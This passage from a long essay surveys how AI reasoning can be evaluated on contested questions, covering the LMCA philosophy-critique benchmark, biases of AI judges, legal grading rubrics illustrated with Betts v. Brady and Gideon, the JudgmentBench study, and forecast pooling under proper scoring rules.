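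where each term stands for the absolute difference between the two raters on that score. (If the human gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall score count, with equal weight.) Opus 4 differed from the main human rater, Emery Cooper, by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, which makes 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, the average difference between the two was 0.139.

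Even this example can be disputed, since a stubborn defender of the argument could reply that the second premise describes Aunt Dahlia's reliability and so is a statement of fact. None of the three raters took even 0.01 off the critique's strength for that possibility. The critique may deserve full marks, or the raters may share a view that other philosophers would question.

### Six raters and 52 critiques

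If the thesis is right, careful people should largely agree about critiques even when they disagree about conclusions. To test how far raters agree, Cooper and colleagues took 52 critiques of 19 positions from the dataset. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were instructed to change a score only in response to points about the critique itself, never just because other people disagreed.

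The table shows how far individual raters were from the group's average final rating, on the same measure of difference. Each range runs from the closest rater to the most distant.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52 critiques | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.169 |
| Critiques that all six rated | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.153 |

These figures make the humans look slightly better than they should, because the average includes each person's own final ratings but not GPT-5's. However, in comparisons between individuals, GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, was also further from Cooper's first ratings than any of three other raters were.

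Most of the large disagreements shrank until no two raters were more than 0.3 apart. Cooper and colleagues report only one critique for which raters held opposite views about whether the conclusion was correct but largely agreed about how strong the critique was. This result fits the thesis. A count of how often raters with opposing views agreed about a critique's strength across the whole dataset would be much stronger evidence.

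Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw the other people's, and this alone reduced her distance from the group's eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. Tiredness or politeness may explain some of the convergence during the seven hours of argument, but not this earlier change. She could consult AI judges' ratings while rechecking, though she found them much less useful than simply looking again. Much of the initial disagreement therefore seems to have come from haste. Other common causes were different readings of the texts and different views about how much detail a refutation needs.

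Three large disputes remained after the discussion. In one, the raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible. Another was about a critique of the view that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. In the critique's example, one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by their government, and the objection is that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Whether this is convincing depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, and the raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

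The last dispute was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposes forced relocation must already have taken this into account, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. A grader who opposes the policy might find the critique decisive, while a supporter might think it only states the obvious drawback.

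### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other benchmarks into a single score for how well models reason about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof.

| Part of the index | Weight | What earns points | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rating critiques as the experts did | About 85 |
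| ACCoRD | 20% | Logically consistent beliefs and preferences | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Correct answers about decision theory | About 100 |
| Whole index | | | About 91 |

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, at 73.6 points (±2.1). Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the LMCA ceiling from about August 2027.

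According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, the LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average. The correlation measures how closely the two rise and fall together, even if the model's ratings are generally high or all sit near the middle of the scale. Both tendencies affected earlier measures such as average squared error. In 2025, only a few leading models had a smaller average squared error than someone would get by giving every critique the dataset's average mark of just over 0.3.

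DTBench tests reasoning about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor or a copy of the agent has done. It uses separate questions for reasoning and opinion. As Epoch AI explains, 407 questions have objectively correct answers, while another 130 ask for the model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box or two, and don't count towards the score. Random guessing gets 40% of the 407 right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%. A model's score therefore doesn't depend on which side of Newcomb's problem it takes or how well it defends that choice.

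ACCoRD needs no answer key because it checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. It collects probabilities or preferences from separate copies of the model. For example, one copy might give a 30% chance that objective moral facts exist, while another gives a 40% chance that they exist and that utilitarianism is true. These answers conflict whatever the truth about morality, because two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone. AI models generated nearly 14,000 such consistency constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

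A consistency test is fair to dissenters, since an unpopular view can be as consistent as a popular one. But an elaborate conspiracy theory can be consistent too, and removing inconsistencies may do little to bring a model closer to the truth. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took the probabilities that GPT-5.1 had given for a set of forecasting questions and adjusted them by the smallest amount that made them perfectly consistent. This barely improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. Consistency is only weak evidence that a model's reasoning is right, although inconsistency does show that something is wrong with it.

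### How the raters' opinions affect the score

LMCA depends heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques have only one. Other researchers' use of the dataset has increased this dependence. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested a model's grasp of arguments by comparing the model's scores on 747 critiques with those of a single reference rater.

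The other raters are not very independent of Cooper. Of the six people in the 2025 test, four co-wrote the paper and the other two helped with it. They may share training, interests and philosophical tastes, and so make the same mistakes. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. Repeating the 52-critique test with, for example, Kantian ethicists and theologians would show how far the agreement extends beyond this group.

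The raters' own conclusions can also affect their scores. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo because it will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique of it points out that the deaf child would otherwise never have existed, and appeals to the principle that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. Many people find this principle appealing at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. A rater who has those objections in mind will give the critique a lower score than one who judges only what is written. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two approaches, but didn't always agree on how.

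The rubric also leaves room for opinion. A rater who can't tell whether a statement is true scores its correctness as the probability that it is. For claims about what is intuitive, the rater should combine their own reaction with a guess about the average person's. A critic can therefore lose marks for having intuitions that most people don't share. Correctness counts for only a tenth of the measure of difference, but the same judgment can also affect the strength and overall scores. Cooper and colleagues found that clashing intuitions caused much less disagreement than different readings of the text did.

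A more serious problem for crediting dissent is that a model loses points whenever it is right and the raters are wrong. Because the human ratings are noisy, an ideal judge would be expected to score only about 85, and a model could score higher only by predicting the raters' quirks and mistakes. The score would not distinguish a better philosopher from a better mimic. LMCA relies on expert consensus about the quality of an argument instead of its conclusion. Experts seem to agree more about quality, and to have better reasons for agreeing, but LMCA still scores a model by its closeness to experts.

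Cooper's review of her own ratings gives some protection against this. She compared them with those of the strongest AI judges, looked again at the biggest disagreements and revised some of her scores. A model's rating could therefore lead her to change the answer key if it reflected something she had missed. But the procedure works only when she recognises her own mistake, so it will miss a point that she cannot follow or continues to reject.

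Models can also score well as judges for poor reasons. In the 2025 dataset, the critiques by language models were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote were almost always strong, so a judge could get many ratings roughly right by recognising the style. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, but it was often obvious to them when a language model had.

### AI judges on contested questions

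A developer who wants to grade thousands of arguments will use AI judges, which may give higher grades to arguments whose conclusions match their own. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) tested this on questions that divide people, such as whether parallel universes exist, whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and whether to paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. The questions came from ten datasets, and each had two defensible answers.

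The researchers gave five models three jobs. When answering questions, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they either compared arguments for the two sides, with a tie allowed, or scored each argument separately from 0 to 10. In debates, two copies of a model argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy picked the winner or declared a tie. The researchers measured neutrality by how often a model called a question debatable, declared a tie or gave both sides the same score.

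The models were generally most neutral when they answered the questions themselves. When they compared two arguments directly, all five became much less neutral. Debates also reduced neutrality on most kinds of question. Separate scoring had mixed effects, and the judges often gave both sides the same score when both argued well. In their comparisons, the judges tended to prefer the utilitarian side of moral dilemmas and to answer "no" to scientific questions on which the evidence is mixed, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections.

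A judge who picks a winner isn't necessarily biased, since one of the two arguments may be better. It might also be easier for models to write a good case for one side. Radharapu and colleagues argue that the judges had fixed preferences, because changing which models debated made little difference to the verdicts. But the figure they report for this is the share of ties, which could stay the same even if different sides won.

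Another result from the study suggests that the judges' scores depended partly on the reasoning. When GPT-4o judged answers such as "yes" and "no" without any argument, it gave both very low scores and was extremely neutral between them. If its scores had depended only on the conclusion, it would have favored one answer even without an argument. The models in the study, which also included Claude 3.5 Haiku, two versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, are all old now, and current ones may behave differently.

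These findings complicate the case for pairwise comparison. Bao and colleagues' AI judges matched scientists better on novelty when choosing directly between two hypotheses, but on contested questions direct comparison most encouraged judges to take sides. One way to reduce this risk is to compare only arguments for the same conclusion, as with the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument. A judge who dislikes the position they criticize has the same reason to be generous to both, so the bias should affect the ranking less.

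LMCA can also test how well a model argues. One model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and the human ratings of existing critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues say this produces fairly accurate ratings, although the index doesn't include them yet. The human examples may help calibrate the AI judge, which matters most when the new critique defends something the judge would otherwise reject.

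### Grading beyond human ability

If models become better philosophers than the people who grade them, human ratings will stop being a useful standard. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests an "escalating ladder" to deal with this. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the graders' preferred answers. Developers would use the grades to produce somewhat better systems, which would then grade the next generation, and so on.

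The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This seems plausible for the first step, as many readers can tell that a great philosopher's work is good without being able to match it. It is less obvious that this holds at every later step, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that it might not. Skill also might not lead to agreement. The ideal Kantian might reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for competence would produce ever more skilful advocates of both theories without settling which is right.

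Bentham's Bulldog would check whether the ladder is leading to the truth by training several different AI systems and trusting the conclusions they converge on. But AI systems can converge for bad reasons. The AI reviewers in Baumann and colleagues' study agreed with one another far more than with human reviewers, and their shared habits are a likely cause. If the first AI graders undervalue some kind of argument, every later generation could inherit the fault, and agreement among the systems would then look like confirmation.

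Bentham's Bulldog also allows graders to count a sufficiently wrong answer as evidence of bad reasoning. An argument that the Earth is flat must contain a mistake, even if the grader can't find it. This approach is sensible and helps exclude contrarian error, but it means that graders can't ignore conclusions entirely. Someone has to decide which conclusions are absurd enough to count against an argument, and in 1984 many doctors might have included Marshall and Warren's theory of ulcers.

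The same essay describes a proposal that relies less on philosophers' judgment, from Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. Developers would train many AI systems to reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions, others to simplicity or to fitting the data. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones about philosophy. An unpopular philosophical conclusion would gain credibility if the method that produced it had done well on the checkable questions.

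One objection is that methods that work on checkable questions may not work on questions that can't be checked. In physics, experiments can correct a researcher who starts with poor intuitions, but ethics may have nothing comparable.

LMCA's early results give some support to each side. Models that were better in general were usually better at judging critiques, as one would expect from Shulman's proposal. But letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Extended reasoning changed Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, where random guessing scores 0.173. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Developers train this kind of reasoning largely on mathematics and programming, and Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that the training doesn't carry over to philosophical questions. More recently, models have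 come close to the ceiling on DTBench, where the answers are checkable, but remain well short of it on LMCA.

### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

Even if an argument should be graded without regard to its conclusion, some philosophers doubt that readers should also ignore its author. In a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that journals should reject papers written by AI. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but readers have limited time and often can't check every step, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention. He thinks that if a human expert chose every word, that is evidence that the argument is worth considering, even if an AI system had produced an identical text.

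A reader can have good reason to treat identical arguments differently depending on who wrote them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20% of unusual arguments by human experts are sound, compared with 5% of those by an AI system, and that a reader correctly judges 80% of both sound and unsound arguments. When the reader approves of an argument, the chance that it is sound rises to 50% if a human expert wrote it, but only to 17% if the AI system did.

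The philosopher Dale Miller replied on Daily Nous that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that authorship hardly matters after it. The same numbers support him, since four independent approvals raise the chances to 98% and 93%. But if the readers share a blind spot, their approvals are not independent, and it takes more of them before authorship stops mattering much. Another commenter disagreed with Miller, saying that papers in top journals still vary greatly and that the author has usually thought about the subject more deeply than any reviewer.

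Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but objected that nobody can reliably verify who wrote a paper. A rule against AI authorship would therefore depend on trust and on editors' hunches. Matthew Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, or its convincing explanation of consciousness. Patrick Lin answered that mathematicians can check a proof, but philosophers usually have no comparable way to check an argument. He added that AI users could flood a discussion with more arguments than anyone could answer.

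Contrary to Schwitzgebel, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue in *Publishing Robots* that journals should judge papers mainly on their excellence. They imagine a man who writes a brilliant paper in his sleep, and expect most readers to agree that a journal should publish it. The example shows that an argument's value doesn't depend on a conscious author, but it avoids Schwitzgebel's problem because they stipulate that the paper is brilliant and that the reviewers know this. To address the problem of limited attention, they would require a human sponsor to check and vouch for each AI paper, and would limit how many AI papers journals review.

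A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) goes further than Schwitzgebel, comparing philosophy to literature and arguing that a philosopher's history and voice are part of the work's value. If so, a score for the argument alone leaves out part of that value. This view is reasonable for Nietzsche but less convincing for a legal memorandum or a critique of approval voting, where the reader mainly wants to know whether the reasoning holds.

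Schwitzgebel's argument is mostly about choosing what to read. Graders of AI work have to read every answer they are given, so they don't need authorship for that choice, but it could still affect how hard they try to understand an answer. One commenter on Daily Nous had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense with enough effort, but no longer assumes this when the author is an AI system. Original arguments are often difficult at first, so a grader who gives up early will miss some of the best ones. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees who suspect improper use of AI to stop reviewing and contact the editor, partly because the suspicion may unfairly lower their opinion of the paper. Removing the author's name won't prevent this if graders can often recognise a language model's writing,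 as LMCA's raters found.

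## How can legal evaluation credit a minority reading of the law?

The law depends partly on what judges and officials accept, whereas the cause of stomach ulcers was the same before and after doctors accepted it. If every court treats a filing deadline as 30 days, a lawyer who files on day 31 will lose, even with an ingenious argument that the deadline is really 60. So a grader who checks a legal answer against what the courts accept is partly checking whether it is true.

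Courts can make a reading of a statute correct by adopting it, but the two lawyers who write and review a benchmark's rubric can't. Legal philosophers disagree about how far judges' agreement determines what the law is. H. L. A. Hart argued that law rests on the tests officials actually use to recognise it. Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should decide cases partly by a theory of justice, so a whole court can be wrong about what the law already requires. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Dworkin's instruction is empty until people agree on what justice means. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this debate, but does have to decide what kind of answer the question requires.

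### Stating, predicting and arguing

In 1961 Clarence Gideon stood trial in Florida for breaking into a poolroom. He couldn't afford a lawyer and asked the judge to appoint one. The judge refused, because Florida law allowed appointed lawyers only for capital charges. Gideon replied that the US Supreme Court said he was entitled to one, but the Court had held in *Betts v. Brady* (1942) that states did not have to provide a lawyer in every criminal case. Gideon appealed from prison, and the Court agreed to reconsider *Betts*.

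If someone had asked in late 1962 whether a state must provide a lawyer for a poor person charged with a serious crime, the right answer would have depended on the task.

| Task | A good answer in late 1962 | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| State the law as it stands | Only if the charge is capital or special circumstances would make a trial without a lawyer unfair | Statutes and cases in force on that date |
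| Predict the court's decision | The Supreme Court will probably overrule *Betts* | What the Court did, over many such predictions |
| Argue for a different reading | Nobody can have a fair trial without a lawyer, so *Betts* should go | The quality of the argument |

An answer that passes off a minority reading as current law has failed, however good its argument. While *Betts* was in force, a defendant who believed such an answer might have gone to trial expecting a court-appointed lawyer and not received one. An answer that only recites *Betts* has also failed if the user asked for the best case against it.

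Some jurists would merge the first two tasks. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, described the law in 1897 as a prophecy of what courts will do. A statement of current law usually matches a prediction of what a court will decide, but the two differ when the court is about to change its mind. Stating the law is hardest to separate from arguing for a reading of it when courts disagree or have not yet ruled. In those cases, a candid respondent says that the law is unsettled before defending one reading.

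Predicting a court's decision doesn't require an opinion about which side is right. *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (Kort, 1957) assigned numerical values to facts that had influenced some of the Court's right-to-counsel decisions, then used those values to predict the others. Most legal commentators considered these decisions almost arbitrary. Baade's *Foreword* (1963) to a journal issue on such methods warned that if the Court had adopted the patterns in its decisions as its own criteria, that area of law would have become rigid. Rewarding AI systems for predicting judges' decisions, and then letting judges rely on those systems, runs the same risk.

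The outcome of a case is also a poor measure of the argument's quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong brief may lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one may win because the law clearly favours its side.

### A threshold for minority arguments

US federal courts have a test for legal arguments that conflict with existing law. Under Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions are supported by existing law or by a "nonfrivolous argument" for changing that law or creating new law. The court may sanction a lawyer who breaks the rule, but an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper.

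According to FindLaw, a legal information site, a novel claim under this rule needs more than a good-faith belief. New Hampshire's Rule 3.1, part of the state's code of conduct for lawyers, sets a similar threshold and expressly allows a good-faith argument for reversing existing law.

The threshold can protect a lawyer who opposes binding authority. According to Lexplug's summary of *Hunter v. Earthgrains Co. Bakery*, a trial court sanctioned a lawyer for taking a position that contradicted the precedent of its own appeals court. The appeals court held that the sanction was an abuse of discretion, because most other federal appeals courts supported the lawyer's position. The Supreme Court also largely adopted that position. This was a fairly easy case, whereas an argument that no court has accepted may look frivolous to a grader who can't follow it.

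A benchmark could use the rule as a threshold, so that the grader may not give a nonfrivolous argument zero just because it disagrees with the reference answer. The claim that wages aren't taxable income, which American courts have rejected many times, would fail this test. Many bad arguments would pass, so the grader would still have to judge how good each one is.

Rule 11 also requires little candour. A lawyer must identify factual claims that still lack evidence, but doesn't have to identify an argument as one for changing the law. The American Bar Association's model rules partly fill this gap by requiring lawyers to tell the court about directly opposing, controlling authority that the other side has missed.

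German law gives exam candidates stronger protection. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1991 that examiners may not mark a defensible answer as wrong if the candidate has supported it with consistent, weighty arguments. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that examiners must grade against a stated standard and that a good answer need not match the reference answer. It contrasts this with language-technology research, where automatic graders are meant to predict the human grade. A grader built that way would learn to repeat an examiner's unfair mark.

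### Scoring Black's dissent

*Betts* shows how much the choice of rubric matters. Betts was an unemployed farm hand charged with robbery in Maryland. The court refused him a lawyer, so he defended himself, and the judge sentenced him to eight years. The Supreme Court majority asked whether the circumstances as a whole had made the trial fundamentally unfair. It decided they had not, because the issue at trial was a simple alibi and Betts had ordinary intelligence and had been in a criminal court before.

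Justice Hugo Black dissented, joined by two others. He believed that the Fourteenth Amendment made the Sixth Amendment's right to counsel binding on the states. But he conceded that this view "has never been accepted by a majority of this Court", set it aside, and argued that Betts should win even under the majority's test.

Suppose an examiner in 1943 asks whether Maryland violated the Constitution, and writes a rubric from the majority opinion. The points and marks in this example are invented.

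| Criterion | Points | Black's dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the Sixth Amendment doesn't directly bind the states | 2 | 2 |
| Applies the test of overall fairness | 2 | 2 |
| Confines *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), the leading precedent, to its special facts | 2 | 0 |
| Reads state practice as showing that appointed counsel isn't a fundamental right | 2 | 0 |
| Concludes that there was no violation | 2 | 0 |
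| Total | 10 | 4 |

This low mark is fair if the examiner wanted a statement of the law as it stood. But if the question invited argument, the last three criteria penalise Black three times for one disagreement. Marking for candour, use of authority and reasoning gives different results, and examiners can also use that rubric to score the majority opinion and Gideon's remark to the trial judge.

| Criterion | Points | Black's dissent | Majority opinion | Gideon's remark |
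|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour: reports current law and says where the answer departs from it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Authority: uses sources accurately and confronts the ones against it | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Reasoning: gets from accepted premises to the conclusion and answers objections | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

Black argued that an innocent defendant who can't present a case properly may be convicted, so Maryland's practice put innocent people at greater risk because they were poor. The dissent loses a point for reasoning because Black never quite explains why the right to appointed counsel should cover only serious crimes. The majority had warned that the rule Betts wanted would extend to traffic courts and even to civil cases. The majority also loses a point, for treating state laws on appointed counsel as mere policy choices, since a legislature might pass such a law because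 it thinks a trial without a lawyer is unfair.

Checking the mark for authority takes some work. *Powell* involved young, illiterate defendants who faced death, and the Court had expressly left other cases open. Black quoted *Powell*'s broad language about the need for a lawyer without discussing that limit. The two opinions also read the same state laws differently. The majority found only three states whose constitutions required appointed counsel in all cases. Black's appendix counted 35 of the 48 states on Betts's side by including statutes, court decisions and established practice. One of them was Florida, for which Black cited a 1907 Florida decision that the majority had cited for the opposite side. Gideon's judge later said that Florida law allowed appointed counsel only in capital cases. Both citations may be defensible, since the majority was considering only the state's constitution,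 while Black was also considering its practice, but a careful grader would at least query Black's.

Another grader could easily move these marks by a point or two, but Gideon's remark would still score far below the dissent, even though both favour giving a poor defendant a lawyer. The majority opinion can still outscore the dissent under the second rubric, so a grader can credit dissent without preferring it. Candour should earn points, but it should also be required to pass. An answer that presented Black's broader view of the Fourteenth Amendment as settled law in 1943 should fail, however good its reasoning elsewhere.

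In 1963 the Supreme Court decided unanimously for Gideon in *Gideon v. Wainwright*. Justice Black wrote for the Court that *Betts*, "if left standing", would have required it to reject Gideon's claim, and he called the earlier decision an abrupt break with precedent. Even this doesn't prove that the dissent in *Betts* was legally correct in 1942. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that *Betts* should be overruled but denied that it had broken with precedent. He argued that *Powell* had depended on its special facts, and that forcing every state to provide lawyers in 1942 would itself have been the abrupt break. In his view, later decisions had then eroded the *Betts* rule until it was "no longer a reality".

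The case law and the Court's membership had also changed. *Looking Back on Gideon v. Wainwright*, published by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, counts at least 22 intervening right-to-counsel cases, with fewer and fewer dissents. It adds that Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had been hard to convince, left the Court seven months before *Gideon*. The Court also adopted a broader rule than the one Black had argued for in 1942. A grader who credited Black for being vindicated would partly be rewarding a view that his dissent stated in two sentences and declined to defend. Any test built from settled disputes would also favour, with hindsight, dissents that happened to win.

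### Whether graders can apply such a rubric

Legal experts don't grade essays very consistently. The 2026 survey reports that when 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, the reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58. By the averaging formula given earlier, the average of four professors' grades would have a reliability of about 0.85, but only if the grades differ because of random error and not a real disagreement over how to treat bold readings.

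AI judges may be weakest on the criteria that matter here. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and both GPT-4o and a human committee graded the results. Although GPT-4o had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored the work far higher than the committee did, mainly because it gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic. The committee found many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o missed. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may be stricter.

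Hiding who wrote an answer is also difficult, as it was with LMCA's critiques. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), legal experts graded anonymous human and AI scripts from an Indian legal exam, but differences in style often made them suspect that an AI system had written a script.

### What JudgmentBench found

Yang and colleagues tested whether rubrics or pairwise comparisons better help lawyers distinguish good legal work from weaker work. Their 30 tasks came from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Sixteen were transactional tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause, and 14 were litigation tasks, such as answering the arguments in a brief.

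The researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write intermediate, good and excellent answers, so that neither rubric scoring nor pairwise comparison would define quality. For each answer, the instructions set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance to the same level. There were 50 versions of each task at each level. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against Harvey's rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed.

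| | Rubrics | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-level answer won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the three levels come out in the intended order and −1 if they come out reversed. It can be so high, even though individual lawyers chose the higher level only two times in three, because it pools their judgments. Each pair of levels within a task had about 17 comparisons. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Extra rubric scores help less if the rubric doesn't measure the difference between levels. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, the higher and lower answers earned the same number of points.

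As with preference training, though, pooling would hide the view of a third of lawyers who preferred a dissenting memorandum for good reasons.

Length accounts for much of the advantage of pairwise comparison. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. The researchers therefore rewrote the lower-level answers to be longer than the excellent ones and had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

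To separate the effects, Yang and colleagues assume that length adds *L* to the excellent answer's win rate when it is longer and subtracts *L* when it is shorter, while everything else adds *Q*. Then 0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437, which gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.07. About two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length, and the excellent answer would win 57% of the time if length were balanced. That is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of judgments. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased, because longer answers may also contain better analysis and rewriting may have changed more than length.

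All eight AI judges tested also did better with pairwise comparison than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level 89.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% with rubrics. When GPT-5.4 scored with rubrics, answers earned more positive points as quality rose (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average) but also lost more to penalties (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), which cancelled the gain. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent work above intermediate work on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing penalties made little difference to human scores. An AI judge that applies negative criteria could be similarly harsh on a dissent, which must discuss more authorities and objections than a conventional answer.

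The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed least with the intended order, choosing the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons. With so few people, this could be chance. Or they may have been less impressed by length or had a different idea of good work. Because the study treats the intended order as correct, its results can't show whether a senior lawyer who disagreed was careless or perceptive.

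None of the tasks tests dissent directly. They include no constitutional or criminal cases, and the levels differ in how well Claude was told to write, not in whether the answer accepts the prevailing rule. Two of the six qualities come close to measuring dissent: judgment, which means willingness to take a position, and nuance, which includes handling competing interpretations. But the human experiment raised and lowered all six together. To find out whether lawyers can credit a minority reading, researchers would have to vary the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning separately while keeping the length the same.

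### Split decisions and new law

Appeals that divided the judges provide questions on which competent experts disagreed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such cases to study AI systems as legal decision-makers. For cases from England and Wales and from Ireland, an OpenAI model read all the opinions, including the dissents, and summarised the facts and arguments. Other models then wrote arguments of varying quality for each side.

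This design can test whether an AI judge follows the better argument even when it supports the side that lost in court. An AI judge that any fluent advocate could sway would credit mistaken dissents as readily as sound ones. But a split decision shows only that the judges disagreed. Some dissents are poor, and even some unanimous decisions are doubtful. A model may also remember how a well-known case was decided, and the case summary may frame the dispute as the majority did.

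*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that models could explain past cases more objectively than people, because they aren't trying to reach particular political outcomes. Radharapu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their AI judges often took sides on contested questions without any such motive.

Split decisions are less useful for testing novel framing, because the judges have already framed the question. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) gave a language model more freedom by having it play several characters who debated and drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. The drafts shared a core of provisions but otherwise varied widely, and several provisions had no equivalent in human law. But most proposals combined familiar constitutional ideas with AI vocabulary, and the characters didn't work through what the new situation would change. A grader who looked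 only for unfamiliar wording could easily mistake these proposals for new legal ideas.

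## Can pooling rules recover what an informed minority knows?

Ten forecasters estimate the probability that A will happen, and the only alternative is B. Before they see any evidence, they think A and B equally likely. Nine of them read the same report, which favours A by 3 to 1, so each puts A at 75%. The tenth hasn't read the report but has independent evidence that favours B by 10 to 1, and so puts A at 1/11, or about 9%. The average of the ten forecasts is 68%.

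Someone with all the evidence would multiply odds of 3 to 1 for A by 1 to 10 and get 3 to 10, a probability of 3/13, or about 23%. All ten forecasters reasoned correctly from the evidence they had, but the average counts the report nine times. A panel of graders can make the same mistake. If nine lawyers reject an argument because they learned the same rule from the same textbook, their votes amount to one piece of evidence, and a tenth lawyer who has read an overlooked case may know more than the other nine combined.

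The forecasts alone don't show which of them rest on shared evidence. To do better than the average, a pooling rule needs more information, such as the forecasters' past records or their guesses about what the others will say.

### When the answer eventually arrives

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which honest reporting earns the best expected score. One example is the Brier score for a single forecast, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that A has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

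*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Other people's forecasts don't appear in the formula, so a forecaster loses nothing by disagreeing with them.

If B happens, the tenth forecaster scores 0.01 and the others score 0.56. If A happens, the tenth scores 0.83 and the others 0.06. Over many questions where A happens 23% of the time, the tenth forecaster would average 0.20 and the others 0.45. A contrarian who forecast 9% with no evidence, on questions where A happens 75% of the time, would average 0.62. Proper scoring therefore separates sound dissent from contrarian error only over a run of questions, because on a single question even this well-informed dissenter scores worse than the others almost one time in four.

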